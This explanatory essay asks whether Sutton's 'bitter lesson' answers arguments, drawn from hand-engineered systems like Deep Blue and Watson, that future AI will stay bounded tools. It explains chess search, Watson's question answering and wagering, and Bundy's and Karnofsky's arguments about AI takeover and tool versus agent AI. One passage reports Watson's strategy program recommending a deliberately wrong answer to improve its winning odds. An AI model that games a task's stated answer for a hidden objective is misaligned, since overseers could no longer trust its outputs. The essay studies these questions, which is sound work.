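# The Bitter Lesson as a Reply to Arguments from Hand-Engineered AI Systems

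## The dispute and its terms

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that is also used to answer an argument about AI's future. The argument starts from IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers built each machine for one job, and neither pursued anything beyond it. On this view, later AI will also be a collection of bounded tools, and people are wrong to fear a powerful machine that reshapes the world to serve some goal. Holden Karnofsky's early version of the argument, quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, groups Watson and the chess program Rybka with Google Maps as software that works out an answer, displays it and lets the user decide whether to act on it.

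The reply is that Deep Blue and Watson are the wrong machines to reason from, because much of what they could do depended on knowledge that people had written into them for a single task. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods built on human knowledge of a domain have repeatedly lost to general methods that exploit growing computation. If Sutton is right, a forecast drawn from hand-engineered systems relies on an approach that has been superseded. Whether this makes the feared machine more likely is a separate question.

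### What Sutton claimed

Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He published "The Bitter Lesson", an essay of about two pages, on his website on 13 March 2019. He wrote that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that draw on computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computing. He treats Moore's law, the long-observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as one case of a wider trend, an exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Researchers mostly work as though the computing available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price of a calculation halves every two years, the same budget buys a little under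 three times as much computing after three years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A team on a three-year project can ignore the smaller increase. A researcher who needs a result before her grant runs out therefore does well to write in what she knows about chess or phonemes, though the real gain she gets is temporary.

Sutton argues that the two approaches conflict in practice, although they need not. Time spent on one leaves less for the other, and researchers grow attached to whichever they have invested in. Hand-written knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use extra computing power. He describes the usual course of events in four steps: researchers build knowledge into their systems; this helps right away and pleases them; progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way; and the breakthrough eventually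 comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because most of the researchers had hoped the knowledge-based approach would win.

Sutton singles out search and learning because they turn additional computing into better results with no further instruction from people. Search means generating possible courses of action and examining where they lead. On a faster machine, a chess program can follow more lines of play to greater depth. Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers in response to data or experience. With more computing, a program can play more games against itself and refine its *value function*, an estimate of how good each position is. A hand-written rule about pawns does not improve on a faster machine. Sutton writes cautiously that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", an observation about the record so far.

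"The Bitter Lesson" cites four cases. In chess and Go, programs that used large-scale search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The Go programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton wants researchers to stop building human knowledge into AI systems and build in only what he calls meta-methods, which are procedures that can find good approximations to the complexity of the world. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should give up looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He wants AI systems to be able to make discoveries as people do, rather than come supplied with the discoveries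 people have already made.

Sutton had already argued in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001) that a system too reliant on manual tuning cannot grow past what a few programmers can hold in their heads. A companion note, *Verification, The Key to AI*, applies a version of this complaint to Deep Blue, which checked its choice of move by search but scored positions with a formula that people had supplied and that it could not assess. Deep Blue is presented as a victory for search in Sutton's 2019 essay and as a piece of hand engineering in the argument from bounded tools. Each description is true of a different part of the machine, the first of its search and the second of its scoring formula.

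The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed Sutton's essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, objected that "ultimately" sets no date, so the lesson gives little guidance about the next five or ten years. He also pointed to problems outside Sutton's four cases, such as factoring large whole numbers, where human understanding has contributed far more than faster chips. Nielsen expected Moore's law, on which the lesson depends, to decline gradually, though he guessed that computing power per unit of cost might still grow a millionfold over the next few decades. He came to treat the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind when looking at each case, which seems about right for a generalisation from four histories.

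Researchers still test the bitter lesson. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) restates it as a prediction and tests it in formal mathematics, where a program must write proofs that a computer can check. Progress there had come to rely on specialised harnesses, the programs around a language model that manage its memory, tools and sequence of calls. In the experiments, a simple loop that gave the model more computing and more attempts could match or beat the elaborate human-designed workflows.

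### Four things a designer fixes

The simple loop and the elaborate workflows were both meant to produce a proof that passes the check, but they differed in how much people prescribed about how to find it. The goal of any AI system can be separated from its method in the same way. A finer division uses the four things its designer fixes: the *knowledge* the system starts with, the *objective* (the quantity that scores its outputs, either while it runs or while it trains), the *actions* open to it, and the *time span* it takes into account. This report introduces the four-part division for analysis, and Sutton does not use it.

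In a hand-engineered chess program, the knowledge includes what people have written into it about rooks and pawns. The objective is to win, the actions are the legal moves, and the time span ends with the game. Later programs replaced the hand-written advice with learning from self-play, so their designers supplied little knowledge beyond the rules. The objective, actions and time span stayed the same.

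Reinforcement learning keeps these things apart in its notation. A designer states a task by giving a set of actions, a reward *R* at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that settles how much later rewards count. From time *t* the program tries to maximise the expected value of

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 39 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 0.99 for about 91 per cent. All of this is part of the statement of the task. The learning method, including any advice that people build into it, is a way of solving that task. Sutton's essay is about solving tasks, and so about the knowledge used to solve them. The worry about powerful optimisers is about how the task is stated, because someone could choose a bad objective, give the system a wide range of actions, and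 set a horizon long enough for drastic steps to increase its total reward.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, drew up a list that runs close to this one. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- underspecification, the ability to reach a goal without concrete instructions on how;
- directness of impact, the ability to affect the world with no person in between;
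- goal-directedness, behaviour that looks designed for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, decisions that depend on one another over time or predictions that reach far ahead.

These correspond roughly to knowledge, actions, objective and time span. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used much the same list, but noted that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition.

Underspecification is roughly the absence of hand-written instructions. So on Chan and colleagues' account, a system that learns its own methods is somewhat more agentic than one that follows written rules, even if its objective, actions and time span are the same. The bitter lesson therefore bears on agency a little, but it is less clear how much closer this brings a system to the feared optimiser. Chan and colleagues decline to call factory robots agents when the robots run with great autonomy but affect only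 the product they are making.

### Goal-directed systems and open-ended optimisation

A system is *goal-directed* if it selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe also produces a definite result, but it is not goal-directed, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

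They make the test precise with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse becomes aware of the change, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should switch to the left, which is the evidence that it has a goal.

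This mouse has two actions and a single step to consider, so goal-directedness alone does not require a complex system. Deep Blue was also goal-directed during a game, since it chose moves for their expected effect on the position and changed its choices when Kasparov played differently.

It can also be hard to tell whether goal-directedness belongs to a system or to the process that created it. A thermostat would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, but designers who knew of the change would have made a different thermostat. Similarly, most programs that have finished reinforcement learning would adapt to a comparable change only if someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

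*Open-ended optimisation* is the pursuit of an objective without set limits on the means, the time span or the part of the world affected. In the firm, a manager who may only set this week's price of bread pursues profit within tight bounds. If she may do anything that raises profit, in any market and for as long as the firm exists, buying out rivals or lobbying to change the law becomes as good a move as cutting the price. Her objective is still profit, but she has a wider range of actions and a longer time span. Real firms fall between these two cases because law, budgets and the patience of owners limit them.

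Other writers define the basic terms more restrictively. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes persistence over extended periods part of agency, and Kenton and colleagues list a definition by Richard Ngo that requires a goal-directed system to have self-awareness, planning and scale, among other things. The definition above requires none of these properties, so anyone who thinks capable systems will have them has to argue that they will.

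### Two questions

The dispute contains two questions, and the evidence for each is different.

1. Does the record of hand-coded knowledge losing to search and learning undermine forecasts that reason from hand-engineered systems to later AI?
2. Do general methods that scale with computing push AI toward more open-ended optimisation of objectives?

If the answer to the question about the record is yes, there is one less reason to expect bounded tools, but no new reason to expect anything else. Similarly, someone who predicted dry weather from a barometer and then learns that it is broken has lost the grounds for that prediction, but has no new reason to predict rain.

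The subject matter also differs, because a system can lose its hand-written knowledge and still have a narrow job. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with the bitter lesson but still argue for specialised AI. As computing grows, they write, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working on proteins specifically. They argue that capacity used for unrelated tasks is unavailable for the one that matters, and that training a model on tasks that compete for the same capacity can make it worse at each.

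Their forecast may be wrong. Their main example, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, is also awkward for the bitter lesson because, as they acknowledge, it owed some of its success to architectural choices specific to the task. But their position is coherent, which shows that someone can accept Sutton's claim without being committed to general-purpose optimisers. A narrow subject does not guarantee a bounded system, however, since a program devoted only to proteins could in principle pursue its objective with no limit on means. The definition of open-ended optimisation is therefore stated in terms of means, time and reach, not the number of subjects.

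Answering yes to the question about optimisation requires a further premise that connects general methods with objectives. Sutton has written about objectives outside the 2019 essay. In notes from 2001, he described purpose as essentially a matter of varying the means to a fixed end. He borrowed a contrast from William James, in which an air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog keeps trying until it finds a way round. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. The 2019 essay does not make this claim. If the hypothesis is correct, maximising reward is enough to produce these abilities, but it remains open whether capable systems could arise in some other way, or how broad a reward anyone would choose to set.

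## What Deep Blue and Watson were built to do

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the best human players at chess and Watson to beat them at Jeopardy! People wrote a great deal of knowledge into both machines, but Deep Blue also depended heavily on search, and Watson on learning.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started alone in 1985, as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. His team's earlier machine, Deep Thought, reached grandmaster level in 1988, and IBM took over the project in 1989. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by four points to two. A rebuilt version won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the winning machine in *Deep Blue* (2001).

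The value of a chess move depends on how the opponent can answer it. *Minimax* search assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. The program generates its possible moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth, then scores every final position. It then works backwards, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

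Suppose a program has two moves, A and B, and looks only one reply ahead. Positive scores are good for the program.

| Program's move | Scores after the two replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| B | +1, 0 | 0 |
| A | −2, +3 | −2 |

The program picks B. Move A could lead to the best position in the table, worth +3, but the opponent has no reason to allow it.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same choice while scoring fewer positions. If the program examines B first, it finds that B guarantees at least 0. It then turns to A and finds the reply worth −2. A can now be worth at most −2, so the program skips the other reply and scores three positions instead of four. If it had started with A, it would have had to score all four, so the saving depends on trying good moves early.

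The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers *b* moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, plain minimax scores b^d final positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta scores

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For the small tree above, this gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. With 35 moves per position, a common rough figure for chess, and a depth of six, it gives 85,749 positions instead of about 1.8 billion. A program with good move ordering can therefore look almost twice as far ahead for the same effort.

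Hsu's main contribution was speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), he recalls wondering what would happen if a machine like Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, ran perhaps a thousand times faster. He already had some reason to expect a good result. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, describes Belle's play-off win over a more selective program as perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. It adds that AI researchers were still slow to accept the idea.

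The 1997 machine ran 480 of Hsu's chess chips on a 30-node IBM computer. Each chip could examine between 2 and 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole system averaged 126 million a second in the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could typically examine every line to a depth of about twelve moves, counting both sides. The team's extension rules made it follow some lines much further, mainly those in which one side had few sensible replies.

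Twelve moves rarely reach the end of a game, so Deep Blue needed an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good a position is without searching further. It was essentially a sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* stands for a pattern on the board, and its weight *w* is the value of that pattern. The chip could recognise about 8,000 patterns. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others concerned pins, trapped pieces or king safety. Some weights changed during the game. For example, an exposed king matters less once most of the attacking pieces have gone.

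According to Campbell and colleagues, the team created and tuned the large majority of these features and weights by hand. Hsu titled a talk about the chip *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, and corrected "nothing" to "close to nothing" in a footnote. Much of the chess knowledge came from colleagues and from grandmasters who worked with the team, above all Joel Benjamin. Automatic methods played a small part. One program changed a weight and compared search results before and after, which helped the team find features that needed more work. A learning method also tuned some values for the pawns that shelter the king.

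People set most of Deep Blue's evaluation weights. The builders' paper describes a large collection of about 700,000 games, which Deep Blue used to guide its openings. The paper does not support the remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, that Deep Blue's evaluation was trained on millions of games.

Deep Blue chose its opening moves using both hand-written advice and statistics. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled a book of about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue checked each one in overnight runs. Once a game left this book, a program used the 700,000 games to give bonuses to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and with good results. The search took these bonuses into account.

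Deep Blue had endgame tables that gave the result of every position with five or fewer pieces and of some with six. Programs had calculated these results, so they were exact and did not rely on human judgement. The tables mattered little against Kasparov, since only one game of the 1997 match came close to needing them.

### Search and hand-built knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue can be described as a victory for search or as a piece of hand engineering, and its builders' explanation of its success supports both descriptions. Campbell and colleagues credit the single-chip search engine, the parallel computer and the search extensions, which all belong to search. They also credit the complex evaluation function and the database of grandmaster games, which came from human knowledge of chess.

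The 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov don't show whether speed or chess knowledge mattered more, because Deep Blue gained both between them. The team increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 and redesigned the chip to recognise about 8,000 patterns instead of about 6,400. Grandmasters also spent much of that period looking for weaknesses in the machine's play. Kasparov never played a version with only the added speed or only the added knowledge.

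Deep Blue also avoided part of the conflict Sutton describes between knowledge and computation. In an ordinary program, each new rule about pawns takes time to calculate and leaves less time for search. Deep Blue's chips calculated patterns in dedicated circuits, so the machine could use thousands of patterns and still examine over a hundred million positions a second. This design was less flexible, because the team could change a pattern's weight in software but might need a new chip to add a pattern.

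The two descriptions of Deep Blue also rely on different comparisons. Sutton compares it with programs whose designers hoped to reproduce a master's understanding and consider only a few promising moves. Deep Blue relied heavily on search compared with those programs, but it looks hand-built next to later ones that learned to evaluate positions through self-play.

### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants answer clues of different dollar values. After the host reads a clue, the first to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. Players therefore need to judge how likely they are to be right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, dates its televised match to 14 January 2011. The match was broadcast a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for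 Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the question-answering system DeepQA. It combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and judging the evidence for them. One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

DeepQA began with *question analysis*. Several parsers analyzed the clue's grammar, while other components looked for the part the answer should replace and for a word giving the answer's type. Here "He" is both, so the answer should be a male person. The analysis also had to recover the relation that somebody pardoned this person on that date.

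The next stage was *candidate generation*. Watson, which had no web access during play, searched its stored texts and databases in several ways and extracted several hundred possible answers. The team designed this stage to miss as few correct answers as possible, because later stages could not recover an answer that the search had not found. For about 85 per cent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick scoring step then selected roughly a hundred candidates for closer study.

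For each candidate answer, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the query. With "Nixon" added, it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than fifty separate programs, called *scorers*, then rated how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared. Another looked for similar sequences of words, such as the date. These two scorers gave "Ford" and "Nixon" almost the same marks, because the sentence contains both names. A third compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage. It rated Ford lower because the clue is about the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon.

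Watson still had to combine the scores. It first merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". It then applied weights learned from training questions with known answers, using different models for different kinds of question. People had written the scorer that could distinguish Nixon from Ford, but training determined how much weight its score received. Watson then ranked the answers and estimated the probability that the top one was correct.

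That probability usually decided whether Watson pressed the buzzer. If the chance of being right is *c* and the clue is worth *D* dollars, answering changes the score on average by

cD − (1 − c)D = (2c − 1)D

which is positive when *c* is above one half. In most situations Watson therefore buzzed if its confidence was above a threshold near 50 per cent.

DeepQA contained less hand-entered knowledge than the argument about bounded tools might suggest. Ferrucci and colleagues examined 20,000 past clues and found 2,500 words for the type of answer. The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so special rules for types such as presidents or rivers would have helped with only a limited share of them. Watson could look up the answer directly in a curated database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. It took most of its facts from encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news reports and similar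 texts, which a program expanded with related passages from the web.

The team also tested DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which have a simpler form than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 it answered about 35 per cent of them correctly without adaptation. After the researchers added components from older TREC systems and retrained the ranking on TREC questions, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. The older systems scored below 50 per cent on TREC, which they were built for, and below 15 per cent on *Jeopardy!* clues. DeepQA was therefore not limited to *Jeopardy!*, though people had to choose the added components.

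Watson's progress still depended on engineers in a way Sutton would recognise. An early version took two hours to answer a question on one processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds, which made Watson fast enough to play but did not by itself improve its answers. The answers improved largely because about twenty researchers devised and combined techniques. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that progress was slowing by 2010 because the remaining problems were very hard or concerned small, specialised groups of clues.

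Computing helped the researchers choose among their ideas. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, or about 11 million processor-hours in total.

### How Watson placed its bets

The pardon clue would have involved a bet only if it had been a *Daily Double*, one of three hidden squares on which the player who finds the square must name a stake before seeing the clue. Watson therefore could not have used its confidence in "Nixon". Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain how it chose an amount. If *S* is Watson's score and *p* its chance of answering correctly, the probability of winning the game after a given bet is

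E(bet) = p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet)

Here *V* estimates Watson's chance of winning from the resulting state of the game. *p* came from how Watson had done on earlier clues in the same category. Watson calculated *E* for each bet it considered.

A neural network estimated *V* from only the scores and the remaining squares. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on millions of simulated games between Watson and two human opponents. They based the simulated humans on records of about 3,000 past episodes, which showed how often contestants buzzed, how often they were right and how they bet. The simulator contained no clues or other language and treated each question as a set of random events.

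In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, which put *p* at 75 per cent. The best bet under the formula was about $9,300. It would have been the $5 minimum with *p* at 45 per cent, and the full $11,000 with *p* at 85 per cent. Watson bet $6,700 because the team had added a penalty for volatile bets and a limit on the loss from a wrong answer. In this case, these restrictions lowered its estimated chance of winning only from 76.6 to 76.4 per cent.

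Watson's betting also allows a small comparison between hand-written rules and learning within one machine. An earlier version followed hand-written rules for protecting a lead or catching up safely, and it won 61 per cent of simulated games. A version that replaced the rules with a neural network, but assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double, won 64 per cent. When the network also received a fresh confidence estimate each time, it won 67 per cent. The old rules had ignored confidence, so the last three points came from better information as much as from learning.

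The network made its worst mistakes near the end of a game, when a few hundred dollars can decide the result. The team replaced it at that stage with live simulation of the remaining clues, a form of search. The average loss in winning chances per bet, compared with the best bet, fell from 0.6 to about 0.25 percentage points.

These figures come from the team's own simulator, which could have favoured methods the team had used it to develop. Results from real games are somewhat reassuring. Before Watson's 55 practice games against former champions, the simulator predicted a win rate of 72.4 per cent. Watson won 39, or 70.9 per cent.

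For *Final Jeopardy*, the closing clue on which all players bet, the team used hand-written rules as well as calculation. *Watson's wagering strategies* (Tesauro, 2011) describes a case in which Watson has $20,000 and its opponents have $13,000 and $7,000. The usual bet is $6,001, which beats the second player by a dollar if she doubles her score. One of the team's rules called for $6,000 instead. This risks a tie for first place but prevents the third player from winning by a dollar if the other two answer wrongly.

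Some of Watson's betting rules approximated a slower calculation. The team first wrote a program to find the best bet against a model of human betting, but it ran too slowly for live play. The researchers found that fairly simple hand-written rules could reproduce most of its output, so they gave Watson those rules. They later made the calculation fast enough to run during a game, which removed much of the need for the rules. The team still kept some for the television match, where it was less sure of its model of the opponents.

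### What each machine could pursue

Both machines mixed human knowledge with general methods, but their designers kept the objectives, actions and time spans narrow throughout.

| | Deep Blue | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge written by people** | Most patterns and weights, the main opening book, rules for extending the search | Many language-analysis and scoring programs, some betting and buzzing rules, limits on risk |
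| **Knowledge from data or calculation** | Statistics from 700,000 games, endgame tables, a few tuned weights | Facts from texts, weights for combining evidence, confidence estimates, the network for judging the state of a game |
| **Objective** | The best score that the search could secure, as a guide to winning | The correct answer; in strategy, the chance of winning the game or placing well in the match |
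| **Actions** | Legal chess moves, which an operator made on the board | Choosing a square, buzzing, answering and betting |
| **Time span** | One game, with an estimate standing in for whatever lay beyond the search | One game in practice, two games in the television match |

Watson's question-answering system was built to identify the correct answer, and its strategy programs were built to win. In testing, Tesauro and colleagues found positions in which a wrong answer gave Watson a better chance of winning than a right one.

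Suppose the leader has $18,800, Watson has $10,000, and the last clue before Final Jeopardy is worth $1,200. The leader answers wrongly and drops to $17,600. If Watson also answers wrongly, it drops to $8,800, exactly half the leader's score. The leader can then guarantee at least a tie for first by betting nothing, in which case Watson can tie by betting everything and answering correctly. If Watson stays silent and keeps its $10,000, the leader will normally bet enough to stay ahead, and Watson will need the leader to miss the final clue.

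Tied players both count as winners in ordinary episodes, so the program recommended the wrong answer. This is goal-directed behaviour, because the program selected an answer for its effect on the result of the game, even though that meant losing money on the clue.

The team chose the objective that produced such recommendations, and it did so after some argument. In practice games Watson simply maximised its chance of finishing first. For the match against Jennings and Rutter, the researchers debated how much a second place would be worth and settled on half as much as a win, so the strategy programs maximised

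P(first) + 0.5 × P(second)

Learning and simulation then worked out how to bet for that objective. The half point for second place came from the team's judgement.

The researchers also overruled the calculation when it left out something they cared about. When Watson was leading in Final Jeopardy, it sometimes had reason to bet only a small amount, in case the player in second place did the same. But if that player bet heavily, Watson could answer correctly and still lose. Watson's objective counted only wins, but Tesauro and colleagues thought losing this way would be embarrassing, so in the first series of practice games they made Watson place the standard larger bet.

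## The case against goal-directed AI drawn from such systems

Deep Blue and Watson pursued the objectives their builders chose, using the few actions their builders allowed. Several writers have used such machines to predict what later AI will be like. Some reason from *narrowness*, the fact that each successful system could do only one job. Holden Karnofsky reasoned from *separability*, the fact that software can calculate the best action without carrying it out. These arguments rely on different facts, though people often conflate them, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

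### The argument from narrowness

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, responds to warnings by Stephen Hawking and others that AI could end the human race. He thinks these fears wrongly assume that intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, which machines are gradually climbing. In his view, there are many kinds of intelligence, and AI systems are very skilled in one small area and have no skill outside it.

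He gives four examples. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could not move its own pieces. Boss, a car built by Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 contest for driverless cars but could do nothing except drive. Watson could neither play chess nor drive. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, but it too needed a person to place its stones.

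Bundy doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The most successful AI systems could each do one narrow task and nothing else.
2. When developers applied the same technology to new areas, they got more narrow systems.
3. Later AI will grow in the same way, one task at a time.
4. To supplant humanity, a machine would have to outdo people in many areas at once.
5. So, for the foreseeable future, AI will be a collection of specialised machines that cannot supplant humanity.

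The evidence for the premise about new areas comes from Watson and AlphaGo. IBM was developing versions of Watson for healthcare, publishing and a talking toy, and Bundy expected each to be as narrowly focused as the original. DeepMind had used techniques like AlphaGo's in programs for other board games. Someone could connect such systems with what Bundy calls a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the system built for it. He reports that researchers generally consider this inadequate, because people routinely combine several mental processes to work on one problem.

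Bundy defends the forecast that AI will advance one task at a time partly by citing the field's record. Researchers had pursued general AI since a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and sixty years later they still had not solved common-sense reasoning. He had seen many waves of excitement fail and did not expect the latest one to succeed.

Bundy also gives a reason that doesn't depend on failure. Engineers understand how birds fly and could build ever closer imitations at ever greater cost, but they have little reason to, because aeroplanes and helicopters already carry people well enough. Bundy, who takes this comparison from Maggie Boden, expects a "zoo" of AI machines, each as intelligent as its task requires. People would coordinate them, notice when a machine couldn't handle a task and deal with the unusual cases. Eric Drexler develops a similar picture in his model of AI as a set of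 separate services.

The argument is more than a generalisation from hand-coded machines, because it also applies to AlphaGo. DeepMind trained AlphaGo by deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, and the program still played only Go. If hand-coding were the whole cause of narrowness, AlphaGo ought to have been noticeably broader, since it had learned much of its skill.

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) rely even less on hand-coding in *AI Dangers*, which appeared in the same journal issue. They credit recent advances in speech and image recognition to deep learning, and say that greater processing power and larger collections of data drove them. Sutton would give much the same explanation. Yet Dubhashi and Lappin conclude that superintelligent machines are a very remote prospect, because the advances had all come in narrow tasks and nearly all had needed large sets of human-labelled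 examples.

Brooks (2017) writes that research on general AI aims at autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and that this had always been his own motive for working on robots. But he says recent successes "are not at all like this", meaning that nobody had built an independent entity with a continuing existence. His remark is compatible with Deep Blue having been goal-directed, since it pursued its goal only for the length of a game.

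Brooks also suggests that learning had not made systems broader because each new problem still needed a good deal of human preparation, including special code to process the input, special training data and a custom learning structure. He writes that AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not adapt to a small change in the rules of a game, as a good human player can. People miss these limits because they judge machines as they judge each other. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can presumably also say how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce the caption.

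Bundy and Brooks wrote before large language models, single systems that can write programs, translate and answer questions on most subjects. The claim that successful AI systems can each do only one task was fair in 2017 but is no longer true of AI in general. This weakens a forecast based mainly on the fact that no broadly capable system had yet worked, though it doesn't settle what goals, if any, such models pursue.

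One of Bundy's own examples shows that the argument also covers less than its conclusion might suggest. In 1983 the US government proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for a person to approve the decision. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, but people had been there to stop any retaliation.

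Such a system would know almost nothing, have a simple objective and look only seconds ahead. The danger would come entirely from the actions people had given it. Bundy accepts that it could threaten humanity, and he blames the people who would trust it. His argument is therefore about machines that have greater general intelligence than people, and it gives no assurance about a narrow machine that can take very powerful actions.

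### The argument from separability

Karnofsky came to the subject as co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. By his summary, the institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to have a *utility function*, a formula that ranks outcomes, and to reshape the world to score as highly as possible on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had assumed without argument that the machine would be an agent.

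His main example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He thought Siri, Watson and Rybka worked in essentially the same way. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions.

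| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given existing data D | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given existing data D |
| **Step 2** | Display A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

Suppose a route planner estimates 40, 45 and 60 minutes for three roads. If it controls a driverless car as an agent, it takes the 40-minute road. If it runs as a tool, it lists all three, and the driver may pick the 45-minute road because she dislikes a bridge on the fastest one. Seeing the options lets her act on a preference that the designers left out of P, the measure the planner optimizes.

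Karnofsky conceded that people can put some programs into an "agent mode", as IBM did with Watson on *Jeopardy!*, but he pointed out that Watson could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score for each. He was right about the question-answering system, which produced such a ranked list before the decision whether to buzz. His point applies less well to the buzzing, since a contestant would hardly have time to read a recommendation and act on it.

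A person moved Deep Blue's pieces, so physically the machine only displayed its choice. But the operator was there to make whatever move it chose. The safety Karnofsky had in mind also requires a person who can refuse to carry out the machine's choice.

In numbered form, his argument is this:

1. Existing software calculates which action would be best as a step distinct from taking that action.
2. Where the steps are distinct, programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display.
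3. More intelligent software will keep this structure.
4. A program that only calculates and displays has no instruction to bring anything about, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive its user.
5. So people should picture advanced AI, by default, as a tool.

Karnofsky relied mainly on precedent to argue that the structure will last. He said that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and that such software kept becoming better than people at new things. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence involves considering and scoring actions before doing any of them.

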